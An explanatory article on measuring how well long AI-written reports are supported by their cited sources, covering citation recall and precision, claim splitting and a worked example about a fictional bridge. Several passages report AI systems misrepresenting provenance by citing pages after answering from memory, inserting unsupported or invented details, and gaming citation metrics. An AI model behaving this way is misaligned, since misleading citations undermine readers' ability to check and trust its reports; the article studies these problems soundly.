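# Measuring how well long AI-written articles are supported by their sources

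## What it means for an article to be supported by its sources

AI systems now write long articles by searching for documents, reading them and composing a text with citations. Most readers know these systems through "deep research" products, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which produce a report of several pages from a single request. The citations let readers check the text against its sources. An evaluator measures how well an article is supported by comparing its statements with the source documents and counting how many the documents support.

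Research on this is recent, and researchers have not settled on shared metrics or terms. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text that language models write from evidence. Of these, 96 came out in 2024, up from 28 in 2023, and the search ended in February 2025. The review counted 300 different evaluation metrics, and only two evaluation frameworks appeared repeatedly across the papers. Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that a sentence matches the document it cites, while others use it to mean that the model actually drew on that document, so faithfulness scores from two papers can measure different things.

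### How a system produces a cited article

The simplest method is to search once and then write once. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used it in ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. A search component uses the question to rank 100-word passages from a large collection, such as the 21 million passages of Wikipedia. The top few, often five, go into the language model's prompt as a numbered list, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model then writes each sentence and its bracketed passage numbers together.

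A deep research system is an AI agent that searches many sources over many steps before it writes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the various designs as converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Several agents often share the work. In the system that *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) presents, reader agents extract information from the search results, an aggregator merges the extracts into a mini-report, an orchestrator decides whether anything is missing, and a writer turns the mini-reports into the final text with citations. The writer therefore works from summaries of extracts. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare the process to a game of telephone, because both the content and the citations can get corrupted along the way.

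Some systems add citations only after writing the text. Of the 126 papers in Schreieder and colleagues' survey whose systems draw on outside evidence, 58% describe systems that retrieve documents before writing, while 18% describe systems that write first and then look for a source for each statement. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. A citation added after writing cannot show where the sentence came from, although the cited document may fully support it.

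### Claims, the retrieved pool and support

A claim is a statement in the article that a source could support or fail to support. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim, while other methods use parts of sentences or whole paragraphs.

The retrieved pool is the set of all documents that the system fetched for the article, whether or not the article cites them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, give this a compact form. The agent's searches build up a pool *D* = {*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ}, and the report is

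*r* = *f*_θ(*q*, *D*),

where *q* is the user's request and *f*_θ is the model with its parameters θ. The parameters deserve a second look. They hold whatever the model absorbed in training, and a sentence in the report can come from there and not from *D* at all.

Reconstructing the pool requires a log of what the system opened. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs, partly because web pages may have changed or be behind paywalls when someone tries to fetch them again. Someone with only the finished article usually sees just the documents it cites, not the rest of the pool.

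A document supports a claim if a reader could conclude from the document alone that the claim holds. This definition comes from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) developed at Google and described in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Before AIS, researchers working on summaries, dialogue and descriptions of tables had each tested for made-up content in their own way. AIS offers one test for all three. Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* from some collection if a generic hearer, interpreting *s* as of the time it is read, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

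The running example for AIS uses a Wikipedia paragraph about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. The paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, was released in November 1968. The statement to test is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. His age isn't stated, but it follows from the two dates, so a hearer would affirm the statement. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested on its own, because it doesn't specify who "he" is or what date it refers to. AIS annotators therefore first ask whether a sentence is interpretable in its context, and compare its full meaning with the source only if it is.

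Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear answer to how much background knowledge a reader may use when judging whether a source supports a claim. For example, a page that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the page supports the total. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because whoever runs the evaluation chooses the level.

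The support judge is the person or model that decides whether the sources support a statement. AIS began with human judges. Gao and colleagues replaced them with a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. They write the model as a function φ(premise, hypothesis) that outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. They join all the passages a statement cites into a single premise, so two passages can together support a statement that neither supports alone. As in AIS, a 1 is supposed to mean that the statement is true based only on the cited passages, though the judge can be wrong.

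The definition does not consider where the model got the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that this is a serious gap. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved documents before it writes. Asked for the capital of Germany, it may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. The output looks the same as if the model had taken the answer from that page. They call this post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

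Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages, copied four consecutive words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The control confirmed that the four words caused the move. However, these rates measure how readily a small model's citations follow matching words, and are weaker evidence of how often citations misstate where a claim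 came from when the passages are unaltered. A support score cannot detect such misstatements, because the cited page still backs the claim. That may be tolerable for someone who only wants to verify a fact.

### An example article

The following article about a fictional bridge is short enough to score by hand. A system fetched six documents, D1 to D6, and wrote five paragraphs of two sentences each.

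| Paragraph | Sentence | Cites | Support in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1. The Harl Bridge opened in 1931. | D1 | D1 |
| 1 | S2. Its main span is 140 metres long. | D1, D2 | D1 only |
| 2 | S3. About 9,000 vehicles cross it each day. | D3 | D4, but not D3 |
| 2 | S4. Ada Moll designed it. | nothing | D1 |
| 3 | S5. Drivers paid a toll for 23 years. | D2, D3 | D2 and D3 together, neither alone |
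| 3 | S6. A footpath runs along its north side. | nothing | none (the sentence is true) |
| 4 | S7. The bridge first opened in 1931. | D1 | D1 (repeats S1) |
| 4 | S8. The main span measures 140 metres. | D1 | D1 (repeats S2) |
| 5 | S9. Repairs closed the bridge in 2019 and cost four million pounds. | D4 | D4 in part: the closure, not the cost |
| 5 | S10. A second deck opened in 1974. | nothing | none (the sentence is false) |

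S5 needs two documents because D2 contains only the year of the first toll, 1935, and D3 contains only the year of the last, 1958. D5 and D6 support none of the ten sentences, and the article cites neither.

### Four questions that come apart

The question "Is this article well supported?" combines four separate questions: whether each claim is true, whether the document it cites supports it, whether any document in the pool supports it, and whether the article as a whole conveys what it should. A sentence can do well on some of these and badly on others.

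S3, the traffic figure, cites D3, a page about tolls that contains no traffic count. A reader who follows the citation might reasonably suspect that the system made the number up, but the count is in D4. S3 therefore fails under citation recall, the share of claims that their cited documents fully support, but passes a check against the whole pool. If D4 is accurate, S3 is also true, and the only fix needed is to change the citation from D3 to D4.

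Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in the reports of three open-source deep research systems to the agent that introduced them. They separated hallucinations, where the agent's material did not support what it wrote, from citation mistakes, where the material did support the text but citations were missing or incomplete. The share of each varied between systems. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, roughly 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

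S6, the sentence about the footpath, is true, but it has no citation and no document in the pool supports it. It most likely came from the model's training. Yu and colleagues find that when the retrieved evidence is too thin for the report the user asked for, the agent fills the gap with information from its parameters. They class the result as an error called "synthesis hallucination". The label is reasonable even for a correct sentence, because the reader of the article cannot tell that it is correct.

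S10 shows why. Its claim about a second deck is false, but it receives the same marks as the claim about the footpath, with no citation and no support anywhere in the pool. Both claims probably got into the text the same way. No measure of support can separate S6 from S10, however good the judge is. That requires checking a source outside the pool or the bridge itself.

A false claim can also be well supported by its source. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC technology reporter describes posting an article on his personal website about the tech journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. He cited a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. A support judge comparing their answers with the page would have passed them, which is the correct result under the AIS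 standard. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether a statement is factual. They treat the source as given and leave its quality to a separate evaluation.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a cited page exists as separate from whether its content supports the claim. The pages cited in the bridge article all exist, since they are all in the pool.

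Checking sentences one at a time cannot show whether an article covers what it should, because that depends on the whole text. Evaluators commonly list the facts that a good article on the topic should contain, called nuggets, and look for each one in the text. If daily traffic and the footpath are on the list, S3 and S6 both earn full credit, even though one has the wrong citation and the other has none. S10 earns nothing. The article also omits every fact found only in D5 or D6, and someone reading just the ten sentences would not notice.

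An evaluation that measures only citation support is easy to game. Gao and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark by submitting the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the correctness score was low because the two copied sentences covered little of what a full answer needed.

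## Dividing an article into claims that can be checked

A support score is the fraction of claims that are supported by their sources. To calculate it, the evaluator first has to decide how much text makes one claim, which claims need a source, and which citation belongs to which claim. These decisions can change the same article's score by more than ten points.

### Sentences, atomic claims and paragraphs

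Sentence S9 of the bridge article reads "Repairs closed the bridge in 2019 and cost four million pounds." It cites D4, which contains the closure but not the cost. If every sentence is one claim, S9 fails, because D4 doesn't support all of it. The evaluator can instead split S9 into atomic claims, which each state a single fact: "Repairs closed the bridge in 2019" and "The repairs cost four million pounds". D4 supports only the first. If each paragraph is one claim, the judge reads S9 together with S10, the false sentence about a second deck, and the two fail together.

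| Unit | What happens to S9 | Supported in the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | One claim, which fails | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Atomic claim | Two claims, of which one passes | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Paragraph | Half of paragraph 5, which fails | 2 of 5 (40%) |

These totals count a unit as supported only if the documents it cites support all of it. The first two totals are close because nine of the ten sentences already state one fact. Checking by paragraph takes the fewest judgments, and some evaluators use paragraphs to compare an article with the whole retrieved pool. But when a paragraph fails, the result doesn't show which sentence was unsupported.

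Atomic claims became a common unit with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies written by language models. As Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, FActScore splits a biography into sentences, has a language model break each sentence into atomic facts, and compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that the source supports. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues published in 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as dates and places attached to them. Both methods can take 100 seconds or more to score one response, according to Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) in *VeriFastScore*. To reduce this time, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims together.

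It isn't obvious how finely to split a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. The sentence divides naturally into one claim per state, but an evaluator could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". These extra claims are easy to support, so including them raises the score.

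Different splitters produce very different numbers of claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies and kept the claims that the original sentences supported. The average number of claims kept per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScore also changed with the splitter.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found a similar spread on 200 long answers from GPT-4. RefChecker, which writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198 facts, while VeriScore extracted 10,686. On a single sentence, however, RefChecker can extract more facts than VeriScore. One example sentence gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker turns this into three facts and VeriScore into one, so VeriScore would give the sentence no credit if only the year were wrong. To avoid this, TriQua stores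 a core fact with separate qualifiers for the year and the exclusion, and would give credit for two of the three parts.

On 157 biographies that people had already scored, however, the three methods ranked the texts similarly. With the main model that Liu and colleagues used, each method's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.88 or 0.89. Scores from different splitters can't be compared safely, but this result suggests that comparing two systems is fairly safe, at least for biographies, if the same splitter processes both.

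A splitter can also misstate the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims, mostly from simple factual responses, and found one that misrepresented the original. Splitters make more of these errors on harder text. In the TriQua experiments, a model judged that the original text supported 99.5% of RefChecker's facts from biographies, but only 92.9% of those from the long GPT-4 answers. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how a splitter could change a birth date while rewriting a sentence, which would lead the judge to approve a claim that the article never made.

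Splitting also doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence for short claims, a model did slightly better judging each claim whole than judging TriQua's pieces, and clearly better than judging pieces from the other two splitters. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when the evaluator has evidence matched to each piece, but can have no effect or do harm when the evidence is coarse. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies a recurring error when compound claims are left whole, in which the model accepts the entire claim on evidence for part of it. A careless judge could pass S9 this way, because D4 confirms the closure.

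### Making a claim understandable on its own

S4 of the bridge article, "Ada Moll designed it", can't be tested on its own, and neither can "He was 25 years old" in the AIS example. Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it alone, while keeping the meaning it had in the article. Decontextualizing S4 gives "Ada Moll designed the Harl Bridge."

How the claims are prepared has a large effect on scores. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) tested this on biographies by 12 language models, changing only the way the claims were prepared. The average FActScore was 33.0% when the text was only split into claims, 46.0% when a model then rewrote each claim to stand alone, and 47.7% when a single prompt did both. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might be better at judging claims that contain an unexplained pronoun such as "he".

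Rewriting a claim to include its context can make a true claim false, because the added context contains facts of its own. Suppose a biography wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino an influential director of the 1930s. One atomic claim is "He was a director", which is true. Rewritten with its context, it becomes a claim that Tarantino was an influential 1930s director, which a judge should reject. DnDScore shows the judge both versions and asks only about the short one. With this method, average scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how the claims had been split and rewritten. Across all the combinations, including those that did not use this method, the same biographies scored from 33.0% to 61.5%.

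Metropolitansky and Larson propose a way to tell whether a claim has enough context. Their example is a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete. A fact-checker might nevertheless find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and mark the claim false. Their test runs as follows:

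1. Write a second version of the claim *C* with as much context as possible, *C*ₘₐₓ.
2. Search for evidence separately for *C* and for *C*ₘₐₓ.
3. Compare the verdicts. If one version is supported and the other isn't, *C* lacked context that mattered.

By this standard, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount in the Bush election needs no rewriting, because only one court fits. The test is more useful than asking people whether a claim feels complete, but it requires two searches per claim, and its result depends on what they return.

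### What splitting cuts away

A text's meaning depends partly on how its facts relate. According to S9, the bridge closed because of repairs. A splitter could reduce this to "The bridge closed in 2019" and "The bridge underwent repairs". A document reporting that flooding closed the bridge in 2019 and that it was repaired in another year would support both claims, and the causal link between them would go unchecked.

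*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often splitting an answer into facts loses information. Four annotators examined 451 facts extracted from two language models' answers by the splitter from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking method that uses web searches. One answer predicted what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition. The annotators found 12.7% of the facts incomplete. About half of these had lost a condition, and 38% involved something ambiguous. On average, SAFE extracted about 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time or cause.

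VeriFact adds a repair step before it searches for evidence. Three language models look for incomplete facts and missing relations. If any of them flags a problem, a model restores the lost context or writes an extra fact for the missing relation. A single model agreed poorly with the annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the three together caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing relations.

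To test whether the repairs matter, Liu and colleagues checked incomplete facts before and after people completed them by hand. The verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Far fewer facts were judged supported afterwards and many more were judged contradicted, so incomplete facts had made the answers look more accurate than they were. The experiment used answers chosen because they had many incomplete facts. In the first sample, 12.7% of facts were incomplete. If a quarter of those verdicts also changed, that would be about 3% of all facts.

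Added context lowered scores here but raised them in the DnDScore experiment, probably because the two experiments added different kinds of context. Replacing "he" with a name helps the judge find the right evidence, while restoring a condition adds something else that the evidence must support.

### Which sentences need a citation

Some sentences in an article need no source, such as "The next section turns to costs." Counting them as unsupported claims lowers a system's score for writing readable prose. But someone has to decide which sentences to exclude, and people find this hard. Metropolitansky and Larson measured how well three annotators agreed on which sentences in AI answers contained factual claims. Agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and rose to 0.72 after discussion and more practice.

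Models are better at identifying which claims need support when they work on sentences rather than atomic facts. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), one setup had a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on sentences and 68.2% on atomic facts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on claims that need support and claims that don't, so guessing gives 50%.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that needs no such classifier. To avoid penalizing common knowledge and transitions, it leaves a sentence out of the count if the sentence has no citation and nothing in the retrieved pool supports it. On one set of questions, this rule raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from 74.2% to 78.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by less than two points for each of six other models.

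The rule has a serious flaw because a system could invent facts without lowering its score, provided that it cited nothing for them. In the bridge article, the rule removes both S6, the true sentence about a footpath, and S10, the false one about a second deck. This raises the score from 5 of 10 (50%) to 5 of 8 (62.5%).

A filter that looks at what a sentence asserts avoids this. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Verifiable by Construction* to study how well language models support clinical answers with exact quotes. They had a model write 222 questions that could be answered from four American Heart Association and American Diabetes Association guidelines. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to discuss a treatment with a patient. Fourteen models answered them. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections, so differences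 in searching could not affect the comparison. The instructions asked for two or three short sentences, with a citation marker and a word-for-word quote after each clinical claim.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the markers, split the answers into sentences, and had a language model keep only the sentences that contained a complete clinical claim. The model dropped background remarks, fragments, refusals and bare quotations. All ten sentences of the bridge article, including S10, would probably pass a similar filter.

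The filter kept 568 of 574 sentences from GPT-5 mini but only 345 of 792 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku often put the quoted evidence directly into its answer, and little of its own text was left once the markers were removed. The percentages reported later for Haiku therefore cover less than half of its sentences.

### How far a citation reaches

A citation at the end of a paragraph might apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph. Zhang and colleagues handle this with an attribution window. With a window of *k*, a citation covers the *k* claim sentences immediately before it, skipping sentences without a claim and stopping at the previous citation. Their main results use *k* = 1. They also report results for *k* = 0, which they don't define in words but which appears to count only a citation placed on the claim sentence itself.

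| Model | Claims covered, *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.7% | 49.6% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini tended to collect its citations at the end of the answer, so it looks careless with a narrow window and fairly thorough with a wide one. Claude Opus 5 cited nearly every claim where it made it, so the window hardly affects its result. The narrow count seems better here because the instructions were to put a marker after each claim, and a clinician who sees five markers in a row can't tell which quote to check.

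A wider window can also give a sentence credit for a citation that doesn't support it. If the window ignores paragraph breaks, *k* = 1 covers seven of the ten sentences in the bridge article and *k* = 2 covers nine. The two added sentences are S4, which inherits the toll documents cited in S5, and S6, which inherits D1 from S7. Neither sentence is supported by the citations it inherits.

Coverage shows only that a citation is present. Zhang and colleagues also checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, and had a model judge whether the quotes alone supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In one case, Opus advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quote included only the drug and the dose, not the starting week.

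The choice of unit explains part of this result. Each claim was a whole sentence, so a sentence with one unsupported detail was counted the same as one with no support. If partial support is enough, Opus scores 97.7%. Atomic claims would probably have given a score between that and its full-support rate. Opus also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, with more details to support, but length accounts for little of the gap. Among claims with a genuine quote, the full-support rate was 37.8% for Opus and 76.9% for GPT-5.4. Giving Opus the same mix of sentence lengths as GPT-5.4 would raise its rate only to about 45%.

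Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had received. When another model searched those sections for better quotes, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The first figure was low mainly because the quotes were too short or badly chosen, so it is weak evidence that Opus made things up.

A citation inside a sentence may apply to only a few of its words. *ALiiCE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about cups that cites one source after "glass" and two after "plastic". The usual method pools all three sources and compares them with the whole sentence. ALiiCE instead uses the sentence's grammar to build a separate claim for each group of citations, "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic". It then compares each claim with its own sources.

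This lowers one score and raises another. On answers by GPT-3.5 with citations inside sentences, the share of claims that their citations supported fell from 80.4% under the sentence method to 75.4% under *ALiiCE*, because a source no longer counts as support for a part of the sentence that doesn't cite it. The share of citations that counted as useful rose from 67.2% to 74.2%, because the sentence method treats a source for half a sentence as redundant if another source covers both halves, while ALiiCE accepts it as evidence for its own half. Mistakes in the grammatical analysis seem harmless, since correcting the wording of the claims changed fewer than 1% of verdicts.

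ALiiCE is a partial answer, because it divides a sentence only if it has several groups of citation markers. S9 has one citation, so ALiiCE would not divide it, even if the writer moved the marker for D4 to directly after "2019" to show that it covered only the closure.

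## Whether the cited documents support the claims

The documents cited for a sentence may not support it, or they may support it but include one that contributes nothing. Gao and colleagues designed the ALCE benchmark in 2023 with a measure for each problem. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited documents fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence. Researchers still report both measures for systems published in 2026.

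### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE divides an answer into statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, which are usually sentences. Each statement *s*ᵢ cites a set of documents *C*ᵢ, which may be empty. With φ(premise, hypothesis) again as the judge's verdict of 1 or 0, the recall of *s*ᵢ is 1 if

*C*ᵢ ≠ ∅ and φ(concat(*C*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) = 1,

and 0 otherwise, where concat joins the cited documents into one text. Citation recall is the average over all statements.

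In the bridge article, S1, S2, S5, S7 and S8 pass. S5, the sentence about 23 years of tolls, passes because the judge reads D2 and D3 together. S3 and S9 fail because their documents don't fully support them, and S4, S6 and S10 fail because they cite nothing. Citation recall is therefore 5/10, or 50%.

Citation precision scores the citations one at a time. A citation *c* is irrelevant to *s*ᵢ if two conditions both hold:

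- (a) φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0, so the document doesn't support the statement alone.
- (b) φ(concat(*C*ᵢ \ {*c*}), *s*ᵢ) = 1, so the other cited documents support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

The test needs both conditions. With (a) alone, D2 and D3 would both count as irrelevant to S5, since each contains only one of the two years. With (b) alone, two documents that each contain the whole fact would both count as irrelevant, because either could be removed and the other would still support the claim. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow that redundancy, since human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

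| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others suffice without it? | Recall of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 for S1, S7 and S8 | yes | no | 1 | 1 each |
| D1 for S2 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| D2 for S2 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| D2 for S5 | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| D3 for S5 | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| D3 for S3 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D4 for S9 | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Six of the nine citations score 1, so citation precision is 6/9, or 67%.

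The last two rows show why precision requires recall. D3, a page about tolls, doesn't support the traffic figure in S3. But it is the only citation for S3, so removing it leaves nothing that could support the sentence. Condition (b) is therefore false, and D3 doesn't count as irrelevant. Without the recall requirement, the bridge article's precision would be 8/9, and a wrong citation would always score 1 if it were a sentence's only citation. The requirement has a drawback, since D4 scores 0 for S9 even though it confirms that the bridge closed in 2019.

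The two measures are equal when every sentence has exactly one citation, because the cited document then gets the same score on both, 1 if it supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

The test for irrelevance gives wrong results when documents partly overlap. Suppose S5 also cited a seventh document, D7, which, like D2, gave 1935 as the first year of the toll. The test would mark D2 irrelevant because D7 and D3 suffice, and D7 irrelevant because D2 and D3 suffice. Only D3 would score 1, although a reader needs at least one of the other two. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had avoided it in a 2023 study of AI search engines by asking people whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. They counted a citation with partial support if the whole set supported the sentence and no single document did. Gao and colleagues didn't adopt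 this for ALCE because no model available in 2023 could judge partial support well.

Qian and colleagues proposed a fix that needs only yes-or-no verdicts. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some group of the other citations supports the sentence only when it is added. D2, D3 and D7 would then all be relevant to S5, while D2 would still be irrelevant to S2. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the change raised the precision of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 51.9% to 67.6%. On another set of questions, WebGLM-QA, it lowered precision for several models, including Mistral-7B, which fell from 66.4% to 62.8%. In principle, the new rule should accept every citation that ALCE accepts, so these drops probably mean that the two calculations also differ in some other way.

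ALCE's original results are mainly of historical interest. Given five passages per question, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ASQA. On ELI5, a set of how and why questions from Reddit, it had a recall of 51.1% and a precision of 50.0%. GPT-4 had lower recall than ChatGPT on both sets and slightly higher precision. LLaMA-13B, an open model without instruction training, had a recall of 10.6% on ASQA.

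An experiment by Gao and colleagues still matters for current systems. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. In a sample of ASQA answers that people also judged, this selection raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%. Recall as judged by people rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, about half as much.

### How other rules change the score

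Evaluators have changed ALCE's rules in several ways, and the bridge article's score depends heavily on which version they use.

| What counts as a success | Bridge article |
|---|---|
| The cited documents together support the whole sentence (ALCE) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| The same, but counting only sentences that carry a citation | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Every cited document supports the whole sentence alone | 3 of 10 (30%) |
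| As in ALCE, with half credit for partial support | 5.5 of 10 (55%) |
| The cited documents together support the atomic claim | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Counting only sentences with citations removes S4, S6 and S10. The effect can be just as large on real reports. In *Wyvern*, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) present a system of cooperating agents that writes technical reports from web pages. They applied ALCE's formulas to the atomic claims in 27 reports, with each claim inheriting all the citations in its paragraph. Citation recall was 73.8% over all claims and 94.6% when they left out paragraphs without citations, which implies that about 22% of the claims had no citation. A reader can use the higher figure to judge how far to trust the citations that are present, and the lower one to judge how much of the report they can check.

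Wyvern also has a final stage that compares each claim with its cited references and rewrites or deletes unsupported claims. This raised recall over all claims from 60.9% to 73.8%. Since the stage checks for what the metric measures, the true gain could be smaller, as it was when answers were selected using ALCE's score.

The RAGTIME track at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, uses a much stricter rule, which requires every cited document to support the whole sentence by itself. Only S1, S7 and S8 pass. S2 fails because of the unneeded citation to D2, and S5 fails because neither toll page contains both years. The rule suits a reader who will click on just one citation. But a sentence that combines facts from two documents can never pass, and combining documents is much of the purpose of a research report.

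Partial credit softens the verdict on sentences like S9. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, use it in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many reports and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Citations contribute a fifth of the reward. A language model scores each claim as follows:

1. For a cited claim, recall is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
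2. For an uncited claim, recall is 0 if the claim needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Precision is 1 if the cited text contains key information for the claim and 0 if it is irrelevant. Uncited claims automatically receive 1.
4. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the scores of all claims are then averaged.

If each sentence of the bridge article is one claim, five sentences score 1. S9 is borderline because the judge's instructions require more than half of a claim to be supported for partial support, and D4 supports exactly half. If the judge still counts this as partial support, S9 gets a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an *F*₁ of 0.67, and the article's average is 0.57. Otherwise, the average is 0.50. The instructions also allow full support when the source supports "most" of a claim, so a long sentence with one invented detail could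 be judged fully supported.

This average makes up only 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on form: whether the citations point to text the system retrieved, whether the cited claims are long enough to be meaningful, how evenly the citations are spread, and whether there are at least six different ones. A report with well-spread citations to real but useless pages could score up to 0.4 out of 1. That may be acceptable in training, where better citations still score higher, but the reward shouldn't be read as a support score.

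Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, object to scoring whole sentences at all. If one unsupported detail makes a sentence fail, a system can raise its score by writing short, unnatural sentences with one fact each. Their framework, MiRAGE, scores atomic claims and can check them against video and audio as well as text. Its citation score, CiteF1, is the harmonic mean of two parts:

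- CiteP is the share of the article's atomic claims that are supported by the documents their sentence cites.
- CiteR is the share of the claims in a reference list that the article states in a sentence citing a document that supports them.

CiteP stands for citation precision, but it is closest to ALCE's citation recall. The bridge article's CiteP is 6/11.

CiteR also measures whether the article includes what it should. For each reference claim *c*, let *D*(*c*) be the documents that support it and *S*(*d*) the article's sentences that cite document *d*. Then

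CiteR = (1/*N*) Σ_c max_{*d* ∈ *D*(*c*)} max_{*s* ∈ *S*(*d*)} support(*c*, *s*),

where *N* is the number of reference claims and support(*c*, *s*) is how strongly sentence *s* supports *c*. Suppose the reference list contains the opening date, the designer and the daily traffic. The opening date earns credit because S1 states it and cites D1. The designer earns nothing because S4 has no citation. The traffic figure also earns nothing, because only D4 supports it and the one sentence that cites D4 is about repairs. CiteR is then 1/3, and CiteF1 is about 41%.

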